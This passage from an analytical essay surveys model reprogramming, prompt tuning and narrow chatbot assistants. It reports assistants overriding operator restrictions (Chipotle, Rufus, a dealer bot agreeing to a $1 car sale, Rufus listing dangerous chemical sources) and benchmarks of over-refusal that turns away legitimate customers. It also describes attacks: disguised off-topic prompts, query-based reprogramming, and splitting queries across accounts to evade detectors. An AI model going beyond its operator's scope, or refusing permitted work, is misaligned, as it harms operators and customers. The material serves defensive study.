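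Prompt tuning works on embeddings, which here means the list of numbers that a language model looks up for each token before its first layer. The user trains some extra lists of numbers and places them in front of those for the actual text. The three methods fill in the formula as follows:

| | Reprogramming | Prompt tuning | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user adds (λ) | a trained pattern | trained vectors | fixed text or visual markers |
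| Where (ℓ) | raw input, or embeddings for text | embeddings or deeper layers | raw input |
| How (τ) | addition, joining on, or a learned function | joining on | mostly joining on |
| Reading the output (O) | a mapping from source labels to target classes | the answer itself, or a trained output layer | the answer itself, or a rule that extracts it |

When an ImageNet model is reused to classify digits, *I* adds the frame of pixels and *O* converts the label "tench" to 0. For the shop's messages, *I* puts the instruction and examples before the message, and *O* extracts the word "refund" from the output. The one-pass method of Li and colleagues also fits this pattern, with nearly all the adaptation in *O*. Distillation doesn't fit because the finished student no longer calls *f*.

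Ye and colleagues point out that some researchers use "prompt tuning" for any change to the input, while others use it only for trained vectors. The formula helps readers get past this confusion by asking what someone added and where.

### Where the analogy fails

Ye and colleagues go further and argue that the three methods aren't fundamentally different. They trace all three to neural networks' sensitivity to their inputs, which also lets a barely visible change to a photograph fool a classifier.

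Reprogramming makes an image classifier read digits or grade eye damage, tasks nobody trained it to do, by exploiting responses that its developers never planned. Instructing a language model is different because developers normally give the model an extra stage of training in following instructions, as Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*. A model that sorts messages on request is therefore doing what its developers trained it to do.

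The survey defines reprogrammability as redirecting a model to tasks other than the one it was originally trained on. For a general-purpose model, it is hard to say which tasks those are.

GPT-4o can take on a new task described in words even though it is robust to learned changes in an image's pixels. In the retest by Zhang and colleagues, those changes hardly affected its answers, but it sorted satellite photographs far better than chance once it had the names of the classes.

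A language model's output also keeps its ordinary meaning, as when it labels a message "refund", whereas a reprogrammed image classifier's "goldfish" means "autism" only because the user decided it should. CLIP falls between the two because it accepts new class names but can't follow a general instruction.

The survey also claims that the cost of adaptation depends mainly on the task and hardly at all on the model's size. This is true if cost means the number of values to train, which is zero for an instruction. But the customer pays for the prompt on every request, and providers usually charge more per token for larger models.

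### Which methods need more than text

An ordinary text service converts each token into an embedding, so customers can choose tokens from the vocabulary but can't submit embeddings of their own. Prompt tuning produces vectors that typed text generally can't reproduce, because they don't match any token's embedding. Twenty such vectors of 4,096 numbers each contain 81,920 adjustable values. Customers therefore need access to the model beyond text input, both to train the vectors and to use them.

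Image programs and the 2018 text attack by Neekhara and colleagues avoid this problem, because the user sends an ordinary picture or real words.

Written instructions, worked examples and automatic searches for better wording need only text, so a customer of a text-only model can use them directly. The only other methods in the survey's three families that such a customer can use directly are those that reprogram the model with real words.

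### Instructions compared with fine-tuning

Yunis and colleagues at IBM compared two ways to restrict Mistral-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to certain kinds of task. The first was a written instruction that listed the permitted kinds and told the model to refuse everything else. The second used the same instruction and also fine-tuned the model with LoRA on 2,048 permitted and 2,048 prohibited requests.

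On six kinds of text task, including summaries and sentiment, the average score rose from 0.25 with the instruction alone to 0.46 with fine-tuning, on a scale from 0 to 1. On mathematics and program execution, it rose from 0.15 to 0.26.

Fine-tuning's advantage is large, but the comparison favours it. For most tasks the score measures how closely the wording matches a reference answer, and fine-tuning teaches that wording directly. The instruction also made the model refuse 10% of permitted requests in the first group and 16% in the second. It included no worked examples, which might have shown the model the expected format. Mistral-7B is small and old by current standards.

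Alderete and colleagues, however, found that their fine-tuned models raised far more false alarms on unfamiliar inputs than a larger instructed model did. Fine-tuning seems to help most when new inputs resemble the training examples and the format of the answer matters.

### Searching for a better prompt

A customer can also automate the search for a good instruction. *GEPA* (2025) describes a method that tries a prompt on some examples, then has a language model read the results, describe in plain language what went wrong and propose a new prompt. It keeps several promising prompts, including some that do best only on certain examples, and develops new ones from them.

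Revising a prompt based on the model's written answers uses more of the output than the search methods for input programs do. BAR reduces each response to a loss, and the label-only attack on text classifiers reduces it to +1 or −1. A written answer can show that the model misread a date or ignored half the question, and the next prompt can address that.

*GEPA* compares its prompt optimiser, also called GEPA, with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights. The paper reports that GEPA beat GRPO by an average of 6% across six tasks, and by 20% at most. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts (attempts at a task), while GEPA needed up to 35 times fewer, or as few as about 690. GEPA also beat MIPROv2, another prompt optimiser, by more than 10%.

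A single rollout can involve several queries to the model, and rewriting the prompts takes further queries. The result also applies only to a limited number of rollouts. GRPO learns more slowly, so it might catch up if given more rollouts.

Even so, hundreds or thousands of attempts are far fewer than the queries that BAR and BlackVIP used on CLIP. The choice of model also matters. In the retest by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 rewrote prompts for CLIP, but the search didn't improve CLIP. This may be because CLIP returns scores and no text, and the scores showed that a prompt had failed but not how.

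### When a narrow assistant does other work

A model fails if it follows an instruction that someone with authority over it has ruled out. An operator that builds a shopping assistant on a general model usually restricts it with a system prompt, which contains instructions that the model receives before the customer's message. The restriction and the customer's request both reach the model as text, and the model has to prioritize the restriction when they conflict.

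In 2026, social media posts claimed that people were using restaurant chatbots as free programming assistants. At least some of these claims seem to be false. Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* cites an unnamed source who said that an internal investigation had found no evidence for the McDonald's story, and that the screenshots and videos were probably fraudulent.

Accounts conflict over whether Chipotle's bot, Pepper, could write code. After a post in March showed it doing so, a Chipotle spokeswoman called the post "Photoshopped" and said that Pepper did not use generative AI and could not code. But Wright (2026), in *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?*, reports that developers got code from Pepper and that one of them connected the bot to a programming tool. Wright says that Chipotle then changed the service to prevent this.

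Such a change suggests the connection had worked. However, Wright relies largely on the developers and doesn't describe an independent test. Wright also says Pepper runs on Amelia, a conversation system that predates ChatGPT's success, but doesn't explain how such a system came to write Python. Chipotle's denial contradicts the developers' account.

The evidence is better for Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. Fast Company reports that users got it to answer questions unrelated to shopping between late 2025 and early 2026. The report relies on Reddit users and a company called Lasso Security. In one test, Rufus wrongly refused to help find a basic item of clothing and wrongly listed places to get dangerous chemicals.

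An assistant can also cause trouble while staying on its subject. In 2023, a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot in California agreed to sell a $76,000 car for one dollar to a user who wanted an embarrassing promise rather than free computing.

CIO's *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026) warns that when users divert a support chatbot to other tasks, its operator pays for the computation. In a passage reposted on SoylentNews, the security specialist Nik Kale estimates that an ordinary support exchange uses 200 to 300 tokens, while a simple programming request uses more than 2,000. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, the programming request would cost about two cents. A few curious customers would cost the operator almost nothing, but software that sent a million such requests would cost $20,000.

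The law may not help the operator much. A lawyer who spoke to Wright compared the Chipotle project to taking too many free samples, and thought a prosecution for hacking was unlikely because the bot was open to the public. Chipotle's terms of use might support a civil claim, but a law professor said damages would be hard to quantify. She saw more legal risk in the developer inviting others to do the same with other companies' bots.

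### How well models keep to their scope

Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, measured the problem with 21 narrow assistants, including ones for banking, human resources and medical appointments. Each system prompt set out the assistant's role, what it should and shouldn't answer, and a standard reply for anything else. The test counted three things:

- how many of 50 legitimate questions the assistant answered
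- how many of 3,351 plainly off-topic exam questions it refused
- how many it refused after another model had rewritten them to look relevant

The table gives averages over the 21 assistants in English for some of the models:

| Model | Legitimate questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
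| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

The last three are open models. The twelve open models in the main comparison accepted 88% of legitimate questions on average, and refused 70% of the plain off-topic questions and 26% of the disguised ones.

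Lei and colleagues combine the three figures into one score, the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate and the average of the two refusal rates. For GPT-5, the refusal rates average 80.87%, and the score is 2 × 99.05 × 80.87/(99.05 + 80.87) = 89.0. A model that answers everything or refuses everything scores zero. But the score doesn't show which error a model makes. GPT-4o mini gets 77.1 and Qwen-3 gets 77.8, although GPT-4o mini turns away more than a third of legitimate customers and Qwen-3 about 1%.

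The paper's introduction understates how often three large open models miss disguised off-topic questions. It gives miss rates of 12.24% for plain off-topic questions and 70.72% for disguised ones, but the rate for disguised questions in the main comparison is 82.96%. The 70.72 figure is the difference in percentage points between 82.96% and 12.24%.

Real assistants may do worse on legitimate questions than these figures suggest. Lei and colleagues kept only questions that all three human reviewers considered on topic, which removes the borderline cases where a model is most likely to refuse wrongly. The off-topic questions are multiple-choice exam questions, whereas someone looking for free computing is more likely to ask for code or an essay. But the commercial models in the test are at least a year old, and newer ones may stay within their scope better.

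### Stricter instructions turn away customers

Lei and colleagues tried adding a reminder of the system prompt after each user message. With Llama-3.3, refusals of disguised questions rose from 4.2% to 85.4%, while acceptance of legitimate ones fell only from 99.6% to 98.3%. With GPT-5, refusals rose by ten points, to 73.4%, and acceptance fell by 0.9 points, or nine questions out of 1,050.

The same reminder made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite much less useful as an assistant. It refused 93.8% of disguised off-topic questions, up from 37.3%, but accepted only 56.6% of legitimate questions, down from 96.7%. If an assistant received 10,000 questions a day, 100 of them disguised, the reminder would make it refuse about 56 more disguised questions and about 3,970 more legitimate ones each day.

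The reminder's effect also varied by language. With it, Mistral accepted slightly more legitimate questions in English, but in Hindi the share it accepted fell from 66.6% to 18.6%. An operator would have to test the wording on its own model in every language its customers use.

A second reminder asked the model to restate the question in its simplest form before answering. It had a milder effect on Flash-Lite, which then accepted 81.9% of legitimate questions and refused 70.6% of disguised ones. Over-refusal also affects models that accept images. *Steering to Say No* (2026) found that giving such a model a narrow persona in the prompt often made it reject legitimate questions in some subjects.

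### Training a model to stay on topic

Yunis and colleagues compared the system prompt with methods that use or change the model's internals. In one experiment, Mistral-7B had to perform the six kinds of text task and refuse everything else. The prohibited requests in the training data covered only mathematics and program execution, so the last column below shows results for kinds of request absent from training.

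| Method | Permitted requests refused | Prohibited requests refused, kinds in training | Prohibited requests refused, other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% |

Preference training trains the model on pairs of better and worse replies. Circuit breakers disrupt the model's ability to answer prohibited requests by pushing its internal values for those requests away from their usual pattern. A probe is a small, separate classifier that uses the model's internal values to determine whether to let a request through.

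The system prompt did poorly, but fine-tuning did even worse on unfamiliar requests. The fine-tuned model had learned to refuse mathematics and program execution without learning the general rule. Fine-tuning did much better in other experiments when the prohibited examples covered more kinds of task, and Yunis and colleagues recommend it where an operator can collect examples that varied.

The methods that work most reliably on unfamiliar requests need access to the model's weights or the values it computes internally, so an operator that rents a model through an API can't use them. The operator can write a system prompt and, where the provider still sells it, pay for hosted fine-tuning.

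Keeping to a subject is also simpler than following all of a company's rules. In one message, a customer might ask how refunds work, which the assistant may explain, and ask for another customer's address, which it must withhold. In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on messages that each involved several rules, across 30 simulated companies. The models mishandled 33.1% of these messages.

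*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) argues that a model can't guard itself and that operators use language models to enforce strict rules that ordinary software could enforce. Software could, for example, cut off every reply at 300 tokens. That limit would cut short the answer to Kale's programming request and leave most ordinary support replies intact, but a customer with a complicated complaint might get only half an answer.

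## When reuse harms the provider and how it can be limited

A customer who reprograms a paid image service still pays for every answer, so the provider gives away no computation. Reuse can harm the provider when somebody else pays for the queries, when the provider forbids the task, or when the customer copies the model and stops buying. Providers can detect methods that send thousands of similar images, but they may also flag honest customers. Methods that send each image once are much harder to detect.

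### Four kinds of wrong

Papers on reprogramming use words such as "theft" and "abuse" for complaints that have little in common. A user might run the model without paying, put it to a purpose the provider refuses to serve, take something the provider spent money to build, or break the contract without doing any other damage. The table shows how these four complaints apply to four cases. CAPTCHAs are puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs.

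| Case | Unpaid computation | Forbidden purpose | Lost investment | Breach of terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A paying customer reads medical images with an object classifier | no | only if the provider bars medical use | no | depends on the contract |
| Someone solves CAPTCHAs through a free photo service | yes | yes | no | almost certainly |
| A stranger sends queries at a business's expense | yes, and the business pays | depends on the task | no | almost certainly |
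| A paying customer trains a copy on the answers | no | depends on the task | possibly | yes, if the contract bans copying |

### Who pays for the computation

Elsayed and colleagues presented reprogramming in 2018 as an attack, and called the theft of computational resources its most direct danger. In their example, an attacker makes the image classifier behind a cloud photo service solve CAPTCHAs, then uses the answers to open spam accounts. They did not carry out such an attack or estimate its cost.

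The example counts as theft only because the photo service doesn't charge for each picture. A reprogrammed classifier processes one framed image per answer, using the same computation as for an ordinary photograph. A customer who pays the listed price per image has therefore paid for the work, whatever meaning they assign to the classifier's labels. Tsai and colleagues, for example, paid Microsoft roughly $20 for their best run with its service.

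Training an input program through an API can even bring the provider unusually high revenue. In a 2026 retest, Zhang and colleagues found that BlackVIP made 754 million queries to CLIP over ten datasets. They ran CLIP themselves, but at the price they paid Clarifai, about $1.20 per thousand images, those queries would have earned a provider around $900,000.

A provider that charges a flat monthly fee, or sets its price below cost to attract business, can lose money on a heavy user. A provider that sells a medical classifier at a high price and an object classifier at a low one might also lose a sale if a customer reprograms the cheaper model for the medical task. That would be lost revenue rather than stolen computation, and it would happen only if the reprogrammed model were good enough to compete with the medical classifier.

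In a guest post on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, Shepherd called reprogramming "relatively simple and cost-effective" for attackers. The tests on commercial services cost little, so an attacker needs little money, but the researchers did pay for what they used.

### Open models are cheaper to run

Someone who wants cheap computation can run an open model for far less than it costs to reprogram a commercial classifier. In the retest, Zhang and colleagues ran the image classifier ViT-B/16 on a single graphics card, where BAR's 1,724 million queries took 668 hours, or about 2.6 million images an hour. Clarifai would charge about $3,100 for 2.6 million images. Assuming the card rents for $5 an hour, the open model would be about 600 times cheaper per image.

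The comparison is inexact because Clarifai's price also covers servers, support and a different model. A customer with 8,000 images would probably rather pay $10 than set up a graphics card. The saving matters only at large volumes, where someone looking for cheap computation would do best to download a model.

Based on the same figures, a free image service would probably lose little money. If its classifier ran as efficiently as ViT-B/16 did in the retest, a million CAPTCHA queries would use about $2 of computing. A commercial classifier may be larger, and handling uploads also costs money, but the spam accounts would almost certainly do more harm than the lost computation.

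A single request to a language model can use thousands of tokens. When users use a support assistant for programming, its operator pays for those tokens, while the company that provides the model receives its usual fee.

A business could be billed for a stranger's images in the same way. Suppose a shop lets visitors upload a photograph to find similar products, and pays an image service $1.20 per thousand uploads. Tsai and colleagues used 23,800 queries on Clarifai's moderation service. A stranger who trained a program with that many queries through the shop's website would add about $29 to the shop's bill. With 75 million queries, BlackVIP's average per CLIP dataset, the added charge would be about $90,000.

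These cases remain hypothetical for classifiers. Neither Elsayed and colleagues nor Shepherd describes a reprogramming attack outside research, and the researchers who tested commercial services paid for their queries.

### Forbidden purposes

Elsayed and colleagues saw a greater danger in tasks that would violate "the code of ethics of system providers". A provider could object to such tasks even if the customer paid for them. For example, a company that refuses to sell face recognition to the police would object to a customer who built it from the company's object classifier.

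Reprogramming also makes it hard for the provider to see what the model is being used for. The provider returns labels such as "tench" and "hammerhead", and only the customer knows what they stand for. The inputs may not reveal the purpose either, because a user can hide both the program and the data inside an ordinary photograph, as Elsayed and colleagues showed.

The danger depends on whether the hosted model gives the user an ability that open models don't. Anyone can download an ImageNet classifier and fine-tune it for a forbidden task, usually with better results than reprogramming, so blocking the reprogramming of a similar hosted classifier would prevent little misuse. A provider has more reason to worry about a model that is much better than any open one, but today such models are mostly general ones that accept written instructions, so a user would not need an input program.

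In the medical case, patients are most at risk. BAR misclassified about a third of the autism test scans on two Clarifai services. If a clinic relied on such a classifier, these errors would matter far more than whether the clinic had paid the provider for each query.

### Lost investment and broken terms

Reprogramming a model leaves it with the provider, so the customer must keep paying to use it, unlike a customer who has made a copy. In the satellite-photograph test by Zhang and colleagues, classifying 8,100 images through Clarifai cost $9.70, while the copy made with AReS classified them without any payment to Clarifai.

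Customers are normally free to build their own model and leave, so a lost sale alone doesn't show that the customer took the provider's investment. In that experiment, most of the copy's accuracy seems to have come from local training. The provider's complaint is much stronger where the copy gets most of its ability from the original, as Anthropic alleges of the Chinese campaigns against Claude.

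Whether reuse breaches a contract depends on the contract's wording, which could forbid certain uses, the training of competing models, or the use of extra accounts to get round a limit. Using an object classifier to read brain scans would break a ban on medical use but neither of the other two rules. Customers can breach a contract even if they pay for every query, as companies in China would have done if they used Claude through resellers, which Anthropic's rules forbid.

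If a paying customer breaks a term and causes no other loss, damages may be hard to quantify, as they would be with Chipotle's chatbot. Closing the account is a more practical remedy, but the provider first has to notice the breach.

### Detecting many similar queries

BAR estimates a gradient by repeatedly sending the same image with small changes. A stateful detector records earlier queries and looks for such repetition. Steven Chen, Carlini and Wagner designed one in 2020 to catch attacks that make a classifier misread a single image. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2022) tested this detector on BAR.

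Comparing pixels directly would be slow, and a small shift of the picture would change nearly all of them. The detector therefore uses a similarity encoder, a small neural network that turns each image into 256 numbers. Zheng and colleagues trained it on pairs of ImageNet photographs. If D is the distance between the two lists of numbers for a pair, the loss is

½D² if both photographs show the same class, and ½·max(0, 1 − D)² if they don't

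Training pulls pairs from the same class together and pushes pairs from different classes apart until the distance between them is at least 1. A pair at a distance of 0.4, for example, has a loss of 0.08 if the classes match and 0.18 if they differ. The encoder measures similarity only roughly, with an accuracy of 63% to 64% on held-out photographs.

For each new query, the detector finds the 50 nearest earlier queries from the same account and averages their distances:

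d̄ = (D₁ + D₂ + … + D₅₀)/50

If d̄ is below a threshold, the detector flags the account. Zheng and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of queries in a random stream of ImageNet photographs.

The provider would then block the account, and the attacker would have to open another. To simulate this, the experiment erased the detector's record after every flag. The detector needs 50 stored queries before it can check the next one, so it can raise at most one flag per 51 queries. The table shows results for two medical tasks, with 55 random directions per estimate for eye damage and 65 for skin lesions.

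| Task | Hosted model | Queries | Flags | Queries per flag | Share of possible flags | Accuracy of the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye damage | AlexNet | 134,400 | 2,266 | 59 | 86.0% | 79.3% |
| Eye damage | ResNet50 | 134,400 | 2,237 | 60 | 84.9% | 78.2% |
| Skin lesions | AlexNet | 51,480 | 980 | 53 | 97.1% | 79.7% |
| Skin lesions | ResNet50 | 51,480 | 973 | 53 | 96.4% | 79.1% |

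With fewer directions, the detector raised 83% to 94% of the possible flags, which is not the same as flagging that share of queries. The last column gives the accuracy an attacker could reach by continuing after every block, which would take about 1,000 accounts for the skin task and more than 2,000 for the eye task.

The true number of accounts might be far higher, because the query counts don't match the training that the paper describes. The figure of 134,400 queries equals 56 for each of the 2,400 test images. At 56 queries per image, the ten passes that the paper describes through the 3,000 training images would take 1.68 million queries, and about 28,000 accounts if accounts were flagged at the same rate.

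The detector works less well if the attacker prepares the program on a substitute model and uses the service only to adjust it. In that case, it raised 68% to 89% of the possible flags. This method had a larger effect on the number of queries, which fell so much that the attacker would need only about 70 to 460 accounts.

But these attackers gained little from the service. Their programs scored 79% to 81% on the substitute, a public model they could run themselves, and 76% to 82% on the hosted model after adjustment. A free service would save them some computation, but if the service charged, they would usually be better off staying with the substitute.

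Zheng and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knows about the detector and tries to avoid it. They also assumed unlimited memory for old queries, which a real provider wouldn't have.

### What 0.1% means for honest customers

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per query is high when the penalty is a blocked account. If false alarms are independent, a customer who sends 1,000 random photographs has a 63% chance of triggering at least one. A provider that blocked accounts at the first flag would soon lose many of its regular customers.

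The provider could instead wait for several flags before blocking a customer. In the experiments above, training a program set off 17 to 19 flags per thousand queries, compared with an expected one per thousand for random photographs. A rule that required five flags within 500 queries would block most attackers within about 300 queries, but few customers who send random photographs.

Real customers don't send random photographs, however. A pet-adoption website, for example, sends mostly cats and dogs, and the encoder learned to place pictures of the same class close together. Such a customer would probably cause more false alarms than the ImageNet stream did, but Zheng and colleagues don't report testing this.

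Their results hint that the problem could be serious for medical customers. In the tests with a substitute model, some programs used only five random directions, so each medical image produced six queries per update, and any 51 consecutive queries came from at least nine images. The detector still raised 68% to 85% of the possible flags, so it must have counted different medical images in similar frames as alike. It might also flag a dermatology company that sends its pictures unaltered, and a test with plain medical images would show whether it does.

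*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) measured false alarms on pictures that resemble one another for innocent reasons. It compared its own detector with Blacklight, an earlier detector that cuts each image into short runs of pixels and looks for runs it has seen before. Both detectors were meant to catch attacks that make a classifier misread an image, so the results may not carry over to reprogramming. The table shows how many sequences of each kind the detectors flagged on an ImageNet classifier, out of 100 sequences of 50 images.

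| Sequence | Blacklight, default settings | Blacklight, tuned | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack queries | 100 | 41 | 100 |
| Unrelated photographs | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| One photograph with varying random noise | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Stills from a surveillance camera | 96 | 0 | 0 |

A customer with a security camera would almost certainly trigger false alarms under Blacklight's default settings. Tuning removed the false alarms but let more than half of the attacks through.

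Lee and colleagues avoid this trade-off by adding a second check. When their detector finds at least 15 similar queries, it looks at how the model's score for one label changes from query to query. An attacker chooses each query in the light of earlier answers, so the scores drift. The scores for camera stills mostly go up and down without a pattern. The detector measures the drift with the Ljung–Box statistic, a standard test for patterns over time:

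Q = n(n + 2) · Σ r_h²/(n − h)

Here n is the number of queries, r_h is the correlation between scores h queries apart, and the sum runs over several values of h. The detector flags the sequence if a Q this large would occur by chance less than 2.5% of the time.

In a harder test, Lee and colleagues mixed attack queries into a stream of photographs and camera stills. Their detector caught 100% of the attack queries with a false-alarm rate of 6%, while Blacklight at its default settings caught 91% with a false-alarm rate of 42%. The paper defines the false-alarm rate in one place as the share of honest queries that were flagged and in another as the share of flagged queries that were honest, so the 6% can't be compared directly with the 0.1% in the reprogramming study. Under either definition, 6% would be far too high for automatic blocking.

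Running the detector takes little time or memory. It checked about 30,000 ImageNet queries in two and a half minutes on an ordinary processor, or roughly 5 milliseconds each, and used about 25 megabytes of memory.

It isn't clear whether the second check would detect BAR. Training a program uses many different images, so the pattern of scores would depend partly on the order in which the customer sends them.

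Detecting attacks account by account has two further problems. An attacker can divide the queries among several accounts, as Lee and colleagues point out. Blacklight avoids this by comparing each query with those from all customers, but then two unrelated businesses with similar pictures could set off a false alarm. An attacker can also send queries through a shop's website. The provider sees only the shop's account and might block the shop, which is the victim.

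### Methods that send each image once

AReS and the one-pass method of Li and colleagues query the service only once per training image. Neither repeats an image with small changes, so a near-duplicate detector would find nothing. Lee and colleagues' second check wouldn't help either, because no query depends on an earlier answer.

The encoder-based detector might still flag these customers if their pictures resemble one another, as brain scans do, but it would flag a hospital that used the service as intended for the same reason. It also has few chances to flag a customer who uses AReS, because that customer stops querying the service after sending the training images. With 160 training images, the detector could raise at most three flags.

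A trained input program also needs only one query per new image, but it is probably easier to recognise because the usual program puts the same frame around every picture. For a 200 × 200 medical image on a 224 × 224 canvas, the frame takes up about 20% of the pixels, and for a small handwritten digit it takes up nearly all of them. A detector like Blacklight, which looks for repeated runs of pixels, should find many matches, but it might also find matches in product photographs that share a white background or a company logo. BlackVIP's patterns differ from image to image, so they would be harder to match. None of the detection studies described here tests a finished program in use.

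Checking each query on its own is less promising because, according to Zheng and colleagues, past attempts to recognise attacks from single images have had little success. Adversarial training doesn't solve the problem either, since a model trained that way was almost as easy to reprogram as an ordinary one.

### Rounding and hiding scores

A provider can also return less information, for example by rounding the scores. BAR depends on small changes in the scores, and rounding removes many of them and exaggerates others. If a score rises from 0.801 to 0.804, a service that rounds to two decimal places returns 0.80 both times, and the estimated slope is zero. If the score rises from 0.803 to 0.806, the service returns 0.80 and then 0.81, and the change in the loss looks more than three times as large as it is.

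Hiding all but the top scores should hurt the one-pass method, which uses differences among low-scoring labels. The closest evidence is Li and colleagues' comparison on ResNet-18, in which every method enlarged its pictures to full size. The one-pass method models all 1,000 scores, while the two Bayesian mappings calculate their weights from only the top few labels or the top one.

| Task | All scores | Top few labels | Top label |
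|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 datasets | 69.1% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Car models | 37.8% | 7.4% | 5.5% |
| Pet breeds | 88.5% | 73.3% | 72.4% |
| Satellite photographs | 93.2% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| House numbers | 60.6% | 78.8% | 79.2% |

The figures suggest that hiding scores would do most damage to tasks with many similar classes and much less to simple ones. However, they do not test the defence, because the Bayesian mappings still use all the scores when they classify a new image. A service that hid the scores would lower these results further. The mappings also had a trained input program, which explains their lead on house numbers.

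Some methods, such as the attack on text classifiers by Neekhara and colleagues, need only the top label, and a customer can also train a copy on labels alone. But Lee and colleagues note that label-only attacks on images often take tens of thousands of very similar queries. Hiding the scores therefore makes a provider's detector more useful against these attacks.

Hiding the scores would hardly affect customers who want only the most likely label. But customers who use the scores to decide which pictures a person should check, or who combine them with other evidence, would lose information they need. Rounding the scores to two decimal places would affect these customers less.

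### Randomised scores and models

Another defence adds randomness to the answers. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes multiplying all the model's raw scores by a random positive number before turning them into probabilities. With raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, a multiplier of 1 gives probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, while a multiplier of 2 gives 87%, 12% and 2%. The order of the labels never changes, so the model's accuracy stays the same.

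In this example, the loss on the top label jumps between 0.41 and 0.14 even when the image doesn't change, while BAR tries to estimate gradients from much smaller differences. A user can reduce the noise by averaging repeated queries, but cutting it to a tenth takes about 100 times as many queries, and the repetition is easy to catch with a stateful detector.

*Random Logit Scaling* reports large drops in the success of five score-based attacks in almost all tests. An older defence, which adds random noise to the input image, lowered the model's accuracy by 3.95% in one test and by 0.9% with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. These attacks all aimed to make a classifier misclassify an image. The results might differ for reprogramming, because an attacker can combine information from many images.

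The scaling would probably be less effective against the one-pass method, because it changes the overall size of the differences between raw scores but not their proportions, which carry much of the useful information.

Honest customers would still get their usual labels, but the confidence scores would become unreliable. In the example above, a business that sends every picture below 80% confidence to a human checker would send the same picture to the checker one time and accept it another time.

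A provider can randomise the model itself instead of its scores. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) presents such a defence and discusses reprogramming as one of the threats. In 2022, Zheng and colleagues knew of no other earlier defence against reprogramming. They objected that its inventors had tested it only against attackers with full access to the model, who could usually fine-tune the model anyway.

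### Rate limits and identity checks

A daily query limit slows some methods far more than others. The query counts in the table come from Zhang et al., Li et al. and Tsai et al., and the assumed limit is 1,000 queries per account per day.

| Method and task | Queries | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| AReS, satellite photographs | 160 | less than a day |
| One-pass method, flowers with CLIP | up to 2,040 | about 2 days |
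| BAR, autism scans on Custom Vision | 10,230 | about 10 days |
| BAR, autism scans on Clarifai's moderation service | 23,800 | about 24 days |
| BlackVIP, average dataset with CLIP | about 75 million | about 200 years |

The limit would prevent the longest searches, but it would hardly hinder someone who copies a model with AReS. It would also block an honest shop that classifies 5,000 product photographs a day. The provider could raise the limit for established customers, but a patient reuser could also become an established customer.

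On a paid service, rate limits stop the methods that bring in the most money. They make more sense for free services and for businesses that pay for their visitors' queries. The shop with the photo search could allow each visitor 50 uploads a day, which few shoppers would reach. A stranger with one account would then need more than a year to send 23,800 queries.

Rate limits and stateful detection both fail if new accounts are free. In the eye-damage experiment, the attacker needed more than 2,000 accounts for 134,400 queries. At Microsoft's 2020 price of $2 per thousand, the queries would cost about $270. If each new account cost $5 in time, phone numbers or payment cards, the accounts would add more than $11,000.

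Identity checks raise that cost, but determined organisations can still get past them, as the resellers of access to Claude allegedly did. The checks also require honest customers to submit documents and wait for approval, and some people have no suitable documents. A provider of ordinary image labels might reasonably decide that the checks would lose it more business than reprogramming could.
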